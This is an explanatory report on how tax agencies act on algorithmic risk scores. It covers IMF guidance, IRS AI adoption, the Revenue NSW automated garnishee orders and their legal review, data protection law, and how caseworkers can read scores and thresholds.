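# Deciding what to do about taxpayers flagged by an algorithm

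## How a risk score leads to action against a taxpayer

Revenue agencies receive far more tax returns than their staff could check by hand, so many run statistical models on their records to give each taxpayer a risk score. The score estimates how likely the taxpayer is to have made an error, committed fraud or failed to pay, or how much money is at stake. A taxpayer with a high score may get a letter, an audit, a penalty, or an order to take money from their bank account. Several decisions determine whether a score leads to any of these actions. Software makes some, officials make others, and managers made a few of them months earlier, when they configured the system.

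Tax officials call the wider practice compliance risk management. Aslett, González and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Administration*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, describe it as an effort to influence how taxpayers behave, usually by mixing service with enforcement. A risk score can relate to any of the four duties the practice covers: registering, filing a return, reporting the right figures and paying. Many countries keep their exact methods confidential, so public accounts tend to describe only the general pattern.

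### From data to flag

The process usually starts with data matching. Software compares what a taxpayer declared with what others reported about them, such as the wages and withheld tax reported by an employer. If the return shows less, the software records a mismatch. Officials decide which outside records to collect, and the comparison is then automatic. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, since the employer may have filed the wrong figure. Aslett and colleagues still think simple matching is more practical than prediction for small countries and for agencies with poor data.

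In the older method of scoring, experienced officials write rules and assign points to each. In a made-up example from Aslett and colleagues, a taxpayer gets 4 points for claiming more than $1,500 in work expenses together with more than $500 for uniforms, 2 points for a motor vehicle claim above $5,000, and 3 points for a self-education claim above $2,000. The software adds up the points and selects everyone with more than 8 for review, so only a taxpayer who meets all three rules is selected. Someone who invents a huge vehicle claim and claims nothing else scores 2 and is not reviewed, while an honest community nurse who buys uniforms, drives between patients and pays for a course could score 9.

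The newer method uses past audits, which analysts divide into those that found a problem and those that did not. They train an algorithm on 60 to 80 percent of these cases and test it on the rest. The algorithm looks for combinations of features associated with past problems, weights them, and scores taxpayers who have not yet been audited. According to Aslett and colleagues, models built this way usually outperform the experts' rules but take more effort to explain. They also depend on present cases resembling past ones, which may no longer be true after a change in tax law. People still choose which past cases to include and what counts as a successful audit, but these choices are less visible.

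A risk score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold. Managers or analysts set it, and they may base it on how many staff they have. In the IMF note's worked example on large companies, analysts set the threshold to select the eight highest-risk taxpayers because they have enough staff to review eight. A return that exceeds the threshold one year could therefore fall below it in a year with fewer staff.

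Software then flags every taxpayer whose score passes the threshold and sends the case on for action or review. A flag is a reason to look into the case. If the taxpayer turns out to have done nothing wrong, it was a false flag.

### From flag to appeal

Flagged cases wait in a queue, which Aslett and colleagues recommend organizing as a single ranked list so that an analyst can always see which case comes next. They object to letting analysts pick from a pool of cases marked high, medium or low risk, because this lets the analysts' own biases influence the choice. With a ranked list, whoever designed the ranking makes that choice instead of the analyst.

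The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something similar with suspected identity theft and refund fraud. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Bracken (2026) reports how Jim Clifford, the IRS director of return integrity and compliance services, described the process. Clifford said that machine-learning models find anomalies in returns. The agency sorts those returns into what he called "buckets", then compares them with a large body of other data to judge whether the risk of fraud is high.

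A flagged case usually reaches a caseworker, meaning any official who handles individual taxpayers' cases. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's compliance and fraud tools in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that in most cases the model supplies a risk score or recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation. Some decisions elsewhere in tax administration need no caseworker. For example, agencies can let software release low-risk refunds and hold back only the claims that look doubtful.

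The caseworker's job is also changing, as the IRS is piloting an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, to do the clerical work after a flag. As Clifford described it to Bracken, the agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that humans would continue to make the judgments. However, they would be judging from a summary, so they would miss an illness mentioned on the fourth page of a reply unless the summary included it or they read the letter themselves.

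How much a caseworker can do depends on their discretion, which is the authority to choose between lawful courses of action in a particular case. A decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is called an override. Researchers describe two ways caseworkers can go wrong when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. Selective adherence is following the algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what the caseworker already believes. A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. An agency can check whether reviewers catch mistakes by using seeded test cases, which have a known correct answer and are mixed in with real cases without the reviewers being told.

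An action is anything the agency does to or for a flagged taxpayer. For cheap actions, such as reminders, the software often applies a rule and no official sees the case. For expensive ones, a caseworker decides, sometimes with a manager's approval. An adverse action is one that deprives the taxpayer of money, time or rights.

The last step is the appeal. A taxpayer who disagrees can typically object to the agency first and then go to a tribunal or court, so the final decision may belong to a judge who has never seen the score. Aslett and colleagues advise agencies to write down their selection method and apply it consistently, partly so that they can defend it on appeal. The taxpayer has to start the appeal, and people who never opened the letter seldom do. Agencies use finished cases to train the next model, so if staff fail to record that a taxpayer won on appeal, the model will be trained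 on that case as though the flag had been right.

### The main actions

The table runs roughly from the mildest action to the most severe.

| Action | What the agency does | What it costs the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Sends a letter, email or text about a return or payment | Little, if the message is correct and clear |
| Phone call | Asks about the return or the debt | Some time, and pressure to answer without papers at hand |
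| Payment plan | Accepts the debt in instalments | A regular commitment, often with interest |
| Desk audit | Checks the return from the office and asks for documents | Hours of finding papers, and perhaps a delayed refund |
| Field audit | Visits the taxpayer or business and examines the records | Days of disruption, and often an adviser's fee |
| Penalty | Adds a charge for error, lateness or fraud | Money on top of the tax |
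| Garnishee order | Orders a third party, such as a bank or employer, to pay the debtor's money to the agency | Wages or savings, with no further choice about when to pay |

The payment plan is hard to rank by severity. A taxpayer who asked for one may find it a relief, while one who agreed to instalments out of fear may default within two months. The rest of the ranking is also approximate, because severity depends on the taxpayer. A desk audit that delays a refund can leave a poor family short of rent, while a company with an accounting department may handle a field audit without much difficulty.

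### Wrong returns and unpaid debts

Agencies use risk scores mainly to find incorrect returns and collect unpaid debts, with different models for each. For returns, Aslett and colleagues list predictions of who is likely to under-report and of how much an audit would add to the bill. For debts, they list predictions of who will pay late or not at all despite being able to pay, and of how a taxpayer will respond to a text message, call, certified letter or visit.

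The agency audits a suspect return to find out whether the taxpayer owes anything, and a caseworker who finds nothing can close the file. In debt collection, the agency has already recorded the amount owed and is trying to collect it. A collection score can still mislead about someone who does owe money, if the agency assumes that a person who cannot pay is unwilling to.

The two jobs also connect, because an audit that ends in a bigger tax bill creates a debt, which then gets a collection score. If the audit was mistaken but the taxpayer never replied because they were ill or had moved house, the collection team receives what looks like an ordinary unpaid bill. The team may not be able to tell from the score how weak the original finding was.

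### Centring the process on the person

In a case-centred process, the tax authority looks for the highest-ranked case. Aslett and colleagues call this the "next best case" and treat it as the ideal for choosing audits. A person-centred process starts with a particular taxpayer, and the authority decides whether to act and, if so, how, when and through whom.

Two people can each owe $4,000 and have the same score, even though one runs a busy shop and ignores letters and the other has been in hospital for six weeks. They get the same place on a ranked list and, if the agency attaches one standard action to each band of scores, the same treatment. An agency that knew their circumstances might phone the shopkeeper tomorrow, but leave the patient alone for a month or write to a relative or adviser with authority to act.

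The same IMF note also describes the "next best action", which is closer to this. A model generates options for contacting a taxpayer, with the channel, timing and likely outcome, or predicts which sequence of steps is most likely to settle the matter. These predictions are about the treatment effect, which is how much an action changes what a taxpayer does, compared with not taking it. A model may correctly predict that a garnishee order will bring in money from someone who is seriously ill, but the agency still has to decide whether to issue the order. That decision depends on the person's vulnerability, meaning circumstances such as illness, abuse or poverty that make them more likely to be harmed by an agency's action.

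Individual attention is expensive, and agencies tend to spend it where the revenue is. The note sorts taxpayers by how likely they are to break the rules and how serious the consequences would be. Under this approach, the agency deals one-to-one with taxpayers who rank high on both and manages the low-risk majority as a group. For large companies, the note recommends studying the industry, the economic conditions and the mindset of the people in charge, though it describes a full study of one large taxpayer as a research project. No agency could do that for every wage earner, so a person-centred process needs a cheaper way to learn the few facts that would change the decision. Aslett and colleagues found that the parts of a taxpayer's file meant to record risk reviews and suggest next steps are often thin or missing, and that automation often stops at planning resources and very basic case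 selection.

"Taxpayer" is a plainer word than "customer" and makes it clearer that people are compelled to deal with a tax agency. Many agencies nonetheless say "customer", and the IMF note uses both "customer" and "client". These terms can remind staff that taxpayers deserve a prompt answer and a form they can understand, and most contact with a tax agency is routine service. But taxpayers can't refuse the service or switch to a rival, so the agency lacks the reason a bank has to keep its customers satisfied. It can also fine people or take their wages. The protections that matter to someone facing a garnishee order are the rights to know the reason, to reply and to appeal.

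### How common scoring is at the IRS

The best-documented recent example of the spread of such tools is the IRS. GAO counted 126 active AI uses there in June 2025, compared with 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022. Seventy-seven were still in development. Only 43 of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The other 83 were for tasks such as answering taxpayers' questions or translating old computer code.

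The rise from 10 to 126 listed uses exaggerates the growth, because GAO found 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 but that the IRS did not list until 2023 or later. The growth was still large, since 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025. The later list also left out several tools that contractors were supplying to help build criminal cases.

Newer counts suggest that the IRS's use of AI is growing, but they are not all comparable. FedScoop found 61 IRS uses in the Treasury's next public inventory, up from 49 a year earlier, but the public list omits sensitive tools and some research, so it cannot be compared with the 126. In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) referred to "hundreds of uses", some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk.

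Over the same period the IRS lost many of the people who build these systems and act on their output. Its workforce fell by 25 percent according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, and by about 20 percent in 2025 according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The IRS has since hired more than 4,000 people, but *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October that total headcount had barely changed. By November the inspector general considered the headcount in line with historical levels but noted that many experienced employees had left, according to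 *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026).

Treasury leaders expect AI to make up for part of the loss and bring in more tax, according to TIGTA (2025). There may be a limit to this, because staff still have to act on the scores. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits. Other officials said that, over time, fewer audits also produce fewer results to learn from, so the IRS may be unable to train new models reliably or update old ones when tax law changes.

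## Deciding which steps need a human decision

An agency with a shrinking staff, such as the IRS, cannot assign a person to every step between scoring a taxpayer and acting on the score. For each step, it can let software complete the work, have software propose a decision for a caseworker to approve, or leave the decision to a person who works from the taxpayer's file. The law settles some of these choices, but fewer than one might expect.

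### Sorting the steps

The agency first needs a list of every step that changes what happens to a taxpayer. The quiet ones are easy to forget, such as a rule that moves an unpaid bill to the next stage after a set number of days. Staff can then ask four questions about each step:

1. Does the statute give the power to a named official, and must that official be "satisfied" of something or hold an opinion about it?
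2. Does the step turn on a fact or on judgement?
3. How much could it hurt the worst-placed person who is likely to face it?
4. How quickly and fully could the agency undo it, and would the taxpayer have to ask?

The statute comes first because it can rule out automating even a harmless step. It also helps with the second question. *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024), a discussion paper for Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, divides the powers of the British tax authority, HMRC, into mechanical and discretionary ones. A single section of an Act can contain both kinds. For example, the same section allows an HMRC officer to correct an arithmetical slip in a return, which is mechanical, and to amend a return if the officer has "reason to believe" that something in it is wrong, which takes judgement.

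Likewise, only some penalties need a human decision. The penalty for a late return starts at a fixed £100, and HMRC's computers already find the people who missed the deadline, work out what they owe and send the notices. But when someone failed to tell HMRC that they owed tax and later disclosed it, the officer must reduce the penalty to reflect the quality of the disclosure, and there is no formula for measuring that. As a rough test, a step needs judgement if staff could not list in advance every fact that might matter and how much weight to give each one. Nathwani points out that conventional software cannot take into account facts missing from that list.

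Software may complete a step if the statute allows it, the step depends on facts the agency already holds, and a mistake would be minor and quick to undo. If the facts are clear but a mistake would be serious or slow to undo, software should only propose the step, and a caseworker should check the facts before approving it. Software can also propose mild steps that involve some judgement, such as choosing between a letter and a phone call, for the caseworker to approve. A person must decide if the statute requires human judgement, or if the step is severe and depends on circumstances that the agency's records may not show.

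An agency can require less human review for steps in the taxpayer's favour. If software wrongly pauses collection for a month, the agency gets its money a month late. So the agency can let software grant a request for more time but allow only a person to refuse one.

| Step | What settles it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about a late return | A matter of fact, and easy to correct | Software completes it |
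| Fixed penalty for a late return | A matter of fact, with a modest cost that the agency can cancel | Software completes it, if the statute allows |
| Pause in collection while a request for more time is pending | Favours the taxpayer | Software completes it |
| Holding back a refund | The agency can release the money, but not the weeks of delay | Software proposes it |
| Opening an audit | Some judgement, and hours of the taxpayer's time | Software proposes it |
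| Reducing a penalty for disclosure | Judgement about the quality of the disclosure | A person decides |
| Garnishee order on a bank account | Severe, and a refund may come too late | A person decides |

The garnishee order is the hardest of these steps to classify. At first it looks suited to automation, because the debt is on record and the agency can refund the money. An Australian state agency automated these orders for years.

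### How Revenue NSW automated its garnishee orders

Revenue NSW collects taxes, fines and other debts for the state of New South Wales. The case concerned unpaid fines and, from 2018 to 2020, state debts such as ambulance bills, but not taxes. The software selected debtors using rules that staff had written, not a machine-learning model. The same legal difficulty would arise with a tax debt wherever a statute gives the power to an official who must first be satisfied of something.

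At one time, only courts could make garnishee orders. The creditor applied, where possible with notice to the debtor, and the court considered the size of the debt and the debtor's circumstances. The Fines Act 1996 let the agency make the orders itself, without notice. *Revenue NSW* (2024), a special report by the NSW Ombudsman to the state parliament, found that politicians debating the bill concentrated on other penalties, such as suspending driving licences, and found no mention of garnishee orders in the debate. By the time of an order, though, the agency had normally sent the debtor at least three notices, and restrictions on the debtor's licence or car registration had failed or were not available.

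The agency issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, about 220 times as many. It began sending large numbers of orders to banks electronically around 2013, and in January 2016 it automated the decision as well. One program held the records of fines and debtors. Another applied the rules, excluded people such as those known to have died, and chose the next action for everyone else. Each night, without an official's approval, the system sent the banks a file of thousands of names, with orders to take up to a certain amount from each person's account.

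Complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. Many complainants agreed that they owed the money but objected to finding out about the order at a shop's cash register, or when they could not buy a ticket home. Revenue NSW would give back $100 for hardship to people who asked, but by then they had already gone without the money.

Revenue NSW changed some of its rules while the Ombudsman was investigating. From August 2016 it told banks to leave a minimum balance, at first $447.70, and in September 2018 it began using a model to exclude people who were likely to be vulnerable. In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that it get outside legal advice on whether the Act allowed it to automate the orders. Revenue NSW added a human approval step instead, believing that this made the advice unnecessary.

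### One approval for thousands of people

From March 2019 an official had to approve the software's selections before they went to the banks. The official received a single report on everyone the software had selected that day, with a set of traffic lights. One light was green if everyone on the list was over 18 and under 70, and another was green if the agency did not know of anyone on it who had died. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole list. One report that the Ombudsman's lawyers examined covered 7,386 people.

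The lights almost always showed green, because the software had already applied the same rules when it drew up the list. A red light pointed to a coding error or an inconsistency. Staff then took the person off the list for a manual check and reran the report.

The official was therefore checking whether the software had followed its own rules. The report came with a spreadsheet of raw data, but the process did not require the official to open anybody's file. Reading 7,386 people's files at one minute each would have taken more than 120 hours.

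### Why one version was unlawful and another was "wrong"

Under the Fines Act, the head of Revenue NSW or an authorised public servant may make a garnishee order "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the debtor. Software can check each of the conditions, but in law only a person can be satisfied that they hold. In October 2020 two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, advised the NSW Ombudsman that under the original system nobody had been satisfied, as the Act requires, and nobody who held the power had made the orders. Their opinion is in the appendices to the Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW*. The Ombudsman agreed, and found in 2024 that using the system from January 2016 to March 2019 was contrary to law.

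The traffic-light version was harder to judge. It put an authorised official in charge, but the barristers doubted whether that official was deciding anything. They were concerned about the rule against fettering discretion, which lets an official follow a policy in ordinary cases but requires them to remain free to depart from it in any particular case. Emmett and Pulsford accepted that Revenue NSW could have a policy of normally issuing orders to debtors who met certain criteria, but not that an official could approve the orders simply because the lights were green.

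Revenue NSW replied that the lawfulness of a decision depends on what the official thought, and that the quality of a form does not prove whether the person who signed it thought about the decision. The Ombudsman accepted this argument. The officials might have understood the Act and reasoned properly, and none had given evidence to the contrary. The Ombudsman therefore did not find that the system was contrary to law between March 2019 and March 2022, but did find that Revenue NSW's conduct was "wrong", because the report officials used neither gave them a clear and complete basis for a decision nor properly recorded that they had made one.

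The findings on state debts were similar. The fully automated version was contrary to law from March 2018 to March 2019, and using the traffic-light version for the following year was wrong because of the risk that it was unlawful. That risk was greater than for fines because the statute on state debts gives the official more general discretion.

### Why the Solicitor General accepted the later version

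Revenue NSW kept revising the report. By March 2022 it included what the official had to be satisfied of and why, what each green light meant, and a note that the official could choose another kind of enforcement. Officials also had to tick a box to confirm they had read and understood it. Revenue NSW restarted the system in this form in May 2022. A year later Emmett, now working with another barrister, advised that the system still did not comply with the Act. The Ombudsman opened a new investigation, and Revenue NSW suspended the system and asked the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, for an opinion.

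Sexton and his co-author, Zelie Heger, concluded in August 2023 that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful. They read the Act as requiring some form of enforcement once its conditions were met, unless the agency used one of its hardship powers. On this reading, the official mainly had to answer two questions of fact, whether the fine was still unpaid and whether 21 days had passed since the agency asked for licence or registration restrictions. The answers were the same for everyone on the list, so one official could reason about all of them at once. The ticked box would be good initial evidence that the official had done so, and anyone who challenged an order would have to prove otherwise.

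They were less sure how many people one approval could cover. They saw no legal limit, but admitted that a court might find it artificial to suppose that anyone could think about thousands of debtors at once.

No court has ruled on the question. The NSW Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's opinion, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on its own state's Solicitor General, but objected to one part of its reasoning. Sexton and Heger had argued that because there were so many decisions, Parliament was unlikely to have wanted officials to consider alternatives or read files in every case. The Ombudsman noted that there were so many because of the technology. Using the volume that automation had made possible as evidence of what Parliament intended in 1996 would be circular.

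### A lawful decision can still ignore the individual

Both sets of lawyers agreed that an official could approve orders in batches without reading every file. Emmett and Pulsford added that the official would first have to consider the kind of information in the files and conclude, on reasonable grounds, that it would make no difference. In their example, an official who decided to make the order regardless of how old or poor the debtor was would not need to find out. An agency can therefore comply with the Act and take money from 7,386 people without anyone considering any of them individually.

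The official was formally free to depart from the recommendation, but Sexton and Heger thought this very unlikely because the official received only the report. An official needs some fact about the person to have a reason to override the recommendation, and the process supplied almost none.

The size of the gap depends on the statute. Under another provision of the Fines Act, Revenue NSW may skip the licence restrictions and go straight to a garnishee order if the debtor's personal circumstances make that preferable. Emmett and Pulsford thought an official using this power could not ignore those circumstances, and Revenue NSW keeps such cases out of the automated system. But where Parliament sets only a few factual conditions, as it often does in debt collection, the law may require very little thought about the person. An agency that wants individual consideration then has to require it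 in its own procedures.

Requiring human thought can also work against a taxpayer. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter from the Australian Taxation Office that appeared to accept a lump sum as full settlement, including interest. According to Emmett and Pulsford's opinion, published by the NSW Ombudsman, two judges of the Full Federal Court accepted that a decision generally involves a conclusion reached through a mental process. No official had reached such a conclusion about the interest, so the man could not hold the tax office to the letter.

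### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Two bodies of law apply to automated decisions about tax. Data protection law limits decisions made without real human involvement, and tax law determines whether the agency has the power to act by computer. An agency can comply with one and still breach the other. Legislators were revising several of these rules in 2025 and 2026, so an agency should check the text in force before relying on any of them.

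In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A national law can authorise such decisions if it also protects people's rights, and the regulation's preamble gives monitoring tax evasion as an example. European data protection authorities have advised that Article 22 still applies if human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An official who ticked one box for thousands of people would struggle to meet that standard, even if the tick was good evidence under the Fines Act.

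The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a score can itself count as a decision (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a person was to meet their payment obligations, and a lender refused them a loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lack protection, because the company that understood the score would owe them nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender could not tell them how the score was calculated.

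Under the ruling, if a tax agency's caseworkers act against nearly everyone above the threshold, a court might conclude that the score determined the outcome and the caseworkers only carried it out. However, the ruling was about private lending, and a tax agency often both calculates the score and uses it, so the gap that worried the Court may not exist there. It is also debatable whether merely opening an audit affects someone significantly enough to meet Article 22's test, though a garnishee order clearly does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but keeping the exception for decisions authorised by law.

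Britain now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions solely by automated means, which it used to ban with some exceptions. The change took effect in February 2026, when part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations that make such decisions must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

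### What tax law allows a computer to do

The 2025 Act does not settle what HMRC's computers may do under tax law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets HMRC do anything that an officer can do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". But Nathwani points to a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment, *Marano v HMRC*, in which Lady Justice Asplin observed that section 103 was not meant to authorise artificial intelligence, and that HMRC could act only through individuals, whether or not they used computers. Nathwani wants Parliament to pass a new law to put HMRC's decisions beyond challenge and to have the debate in public.

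Germany has legislated in more detail. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management to decide which returns need further investigation. Officials must examine the cases the system picks out and a sufficient number chosen at random. They must also be able to select cases themselves, and the tax authorities must review the system regularly. Under section 155(4), a computer can issue a tax assessment with no official involved, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated field on the return. This is an easy way to let people with unusual circumstances leave the automated process, though it helps only those who know what the field is for.

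Courts elsewhere have objected to scoring systems with a weaker legal basis. Nathwani cites the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI. In 2020, a court in The Hague found that it breached the right to private life. People did not know that the system had scored them, or which factors had counted. Slovakia's Constitutional Court found similar faults in the tax authority's use of sales data to score businesses for VAT fraud.

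The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as human oversight and record-keeping on "high-risk" systems, including many used in law enforcement. These duties would usually not apply to a model that selects returns for audit, because the Act's preamble keeps systems meant specifically for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities out of the law-enforcement category. They might apply to a tool for criminal tax investigations, or to one that assesses claims for public benefits, which some tax agencies also pay. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

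From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers, including the Australian Taxation Office, to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, where these could significantly affect people. This duty does not require a human decision, and it does not apply to Revenue NSW, which comes under state privacy law. Following the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting in November 2024 on a common legal framework for automated decisions across the federal government.

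### Safeguards, and the case against more human steps

Nathwani's paper, published in September 2024, proposes safeguards that taxpayers could enforce. HMRC's existing charter sets out only aspirational standards, and taxpayers cannot rely on it in the tax tribunals. Nathwani would prefer a statute on AI in tax, with a binding AI charter as the second choice. Either would list prohibited uses of AI, set a technical standard for avoiding bias and require HMRC to retrain its models at set intervals. HMRC would also have to tell taxpayers when AI had made a decision that directly affected them, and give the reasons for it. Risk scores might be exempt from this duty if HMRC publicly disclosed that it used AI to produce them.

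The most specific proposal is a trial period after launch. HMRC officers would decide a share of the cases themselves, perhaps half, using the same information as the model but without relying on its answer. HMRC would compare the results against an error range it had published beforehand. If the model stayed within the range, the share would fall to perhaps a quarter for a second period, and after that HMRC would rely on annual audits. If the model fell outside the range, HMRC's commissioners would have to decide whether to retrain it, withdraw it or carry on.

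These safeguards would apply to AI, particularly machine learning that makes discretionary decisions. They would not have covered the garnishee system, which used ordinary coded rules to choose whose money to take. An agency would do better to apply them according to how a step affects people, regardless of the software used.

Nathwani argues against having an officer re-examine every decision a model makes. A thorough review duplicates the model's work and loses the consistency that was a reason for using the model, while a quick review is likely to suffer from automation bias. The traffic-light report was an extreme case of the second problem, and it also allowed Revenue NSW to believe that it had dealt with the legal question.

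The complaints about garnishee orders support this argument. They fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 in 2017–18, before any official was approving the lists and while the agency was issuing enormous numbers of orders. The NSW Ombudsman thinks the long-term decline was probably due to changes such as the minimum balance and the exclusion of vulnerable people, both of which are automatic. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many people who lose money never complain, and from 2020 the system was out of use for long periods. Still, the minimum balance, which left everyone enough for groceries, probably did more good than the daily approval.

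An error in the software affects everyone it applies to, so even a low error rate can harm more people than a careless official, whose mistakes affect only their own cases. Rules also cannot allow for circumstances that nobody thought of when writing them. This is a reason to have officials decide the cases that the rules handle badly, and to leave the thousands that the rules handle well to the software.

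Sexton and Heger had warned that an order could be unlawful if nobody had considered something relevant in the debtor's file, such as a letter explaining their situation. The Ombudsman recommended, among other things, that Revenue NSW find and record such submissions, including those made by phone, and either take the case out of the automated process or show the submission to the official before the order goes out. The NSW Government has said it will carry out all the Ombudsman's recommendations.

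## What a risk score says about one taxpayer

The officials who approved Revenue NSW's lists knew almost nothing about any of the debtors. A caseworker who handles cases one at a time has more information, and often sees the risk score first. The score summarises what auditors found in other returns with similar features, so it is a good reason to check one return before another, but it does not show what this taxpayer did.

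### Reading the number

A model is calibrated if its scores match the error rates auditors later find. Among taxpayers with a score of 30 percent, about 30 in every 100 should have a wrong return. A caseworker can then read the score as a frequency, but can't tell from it which 30 taxpayers have the wrong returns.

Many scores only rank taxpayers and are not probabilities. A nurse who scores 9 points under a set of rules ranks ahead of someone with 8, but that doesn't mean the nurse's return has a 9 percent or a 90 percent chance of being wrong. Even the ranking can be odd. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) examined the model that the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 to rank returns claiming refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. The model had 44 rules for predicting that an audit would change a return, each with a confidence value. It calculated a return's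 score from the number of rules triggered and the total of their confidence values. GAO found that one return could trigger all the same rules as another, plus others, and still get a lower score. A simple average would have this effect. A return that triggers one rule worth 0.9 averages 0.9, and a return that also triggers a rule worth 0.5 averages 0.7.

A model can also be calibrated for taxpayers as a whole but not for some groups of them. If it overstates the risk for carers and understates it for landlords, the two errors may cancel out in the total. The agency will notice the errors only if it checks each group separately.

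### Where the threshold falls

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns, of which 5,000 are materially wrong. It flags the 6,000 with the highest scores and catches 3,000 of the wrong ones, so half the flagged returns had no material error. A manager then finds money for more staff and lowers the threshold to flag another 6,000.

| | First 6,000 flags | Next 6,000 flags | All 12,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
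| Wrong returns caught | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| False flags | 3,000 | 5,100 | 8,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| Share of all wrong returns caught | 60% | 18% | 78% |

The second batch catches only 900 more wrong returns, and 85 percent of the added flags are false. This is expected of a model that works, because the returns it ranks highest are the most likely to be wrong. But if a caseworker handling a file from the second batch knew only that 32.5 percent of all flags are correct, they would think the flag more than twice as reliable as it is. The caseworker needs the percentage for returns with scores close to this taxpayer's.

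Statisticians call the share of flags that are right "precision" and the share of wrong returns caught "recall". Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. "Accuracy", the share of all returns classified correctly, doesn't show either one. When the model flags 6,000 returns, it misclassifies 3,000 correct returns and misses 2,000 wrong ones, so its accuracy is about 95 percent. An agency that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy.

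Precision also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose only 1,000 returns were wrong. If the model still caught 60 percent of them and flagged the same share of correct returns as in the first batch, about 16 percent of its flags would be right. Deliberate fraud is rarer than error, so a fraud flag may deserve less trust than an error flag from an equally good model.

The second batch is still useful. A taxpayer in it is three times as likely as the average taxpayer to have a wrong return, which may justify a polite letter but would be a poor basis for freezing a refund.

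### What the score leaves out

A model trained to predict audit adjustments cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake if the audit records do not. A tax preparer, rather than the taxpayer, may also be responsible for the error. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) reported that dishonest preparers disproportionately file returns for vulnerable people, including those with low incomes or limited English. A score for error also doesn't measure whether the taxpayer could pay a bigger bill. Some agencies have separate models for ability to pay and for vulnerability, but those models also make errors.

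Recent events are often missing too. The IRS checks claims for children against a federal registry of child support cases, and GAO found that the registry may not reflect where a child lives now, especially since parents have to report changes themselves. A father whose daughter moved in with him last spring can look like someone making a false claim. In 2011 the IRS judged the registry too unreliable to justify freezing refunds without an audit, but it has continued to use the registry to choose whom to audit. It also uses birth records, which list only parents, even though a grandmother raising her grandson may be entitled to claim him.

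The score usually comes before the taxpayer's reply, so the caseworker has to combine the two. Among 100 people from the first batch, 50 have wrong returns and 50 have correct ones. Suppose 40 of those with correct returns and 5 of those with wrong ones send convincing documents. Of these 45 people, 5 have wrong returns, so the chance of error falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. Among the 55 who did not send convincing documents, it rises to 82 percent, but 10 of them have correct returns.

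A caseworker should not count the same fact twice. If a large vehicle claim has already raised the score, seeing that claim in the file is no reason for more suspicion. A mechanic's invoice or a letter from a hospital is new information.

### Learning from past audits

An agency normally finds out whether a return was wrong only if it audits the return. Suppose auditors spent ten years on cafés and rarely looked at dentists. Their records would contain many signs of a wrong café return and few of a wrong dental one. A model trained on those records would tend to flag cafés, even if dentists misreported just as much. Each year's audit results would then add to the imbalance.

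The recorded outcomes can also be misleading. GAO found that 25 to 36 percent of the audits chosen by the IRS's main system for refundable credits between 2017 and 2022 ended because the taxpayer did not reply. When this happened before the refund went out, the IRS withheld the money and counted the audit as having changed the return, just as if it had found an error. In the invented example, this practice would record the 10 people with correct returns and no documents as having been wrong. A model trained on such cases may partly be predicting who doesn't answer letters.

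IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others. They acknowledged that some who did not reply were probably eligible for their credits, but said earlier research had not suggested there were many. They also estimated that counting non-replies as errors overstated the error rate to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. GAO recommended calculating the results with and without these cases, which would help show how much they affect the results.

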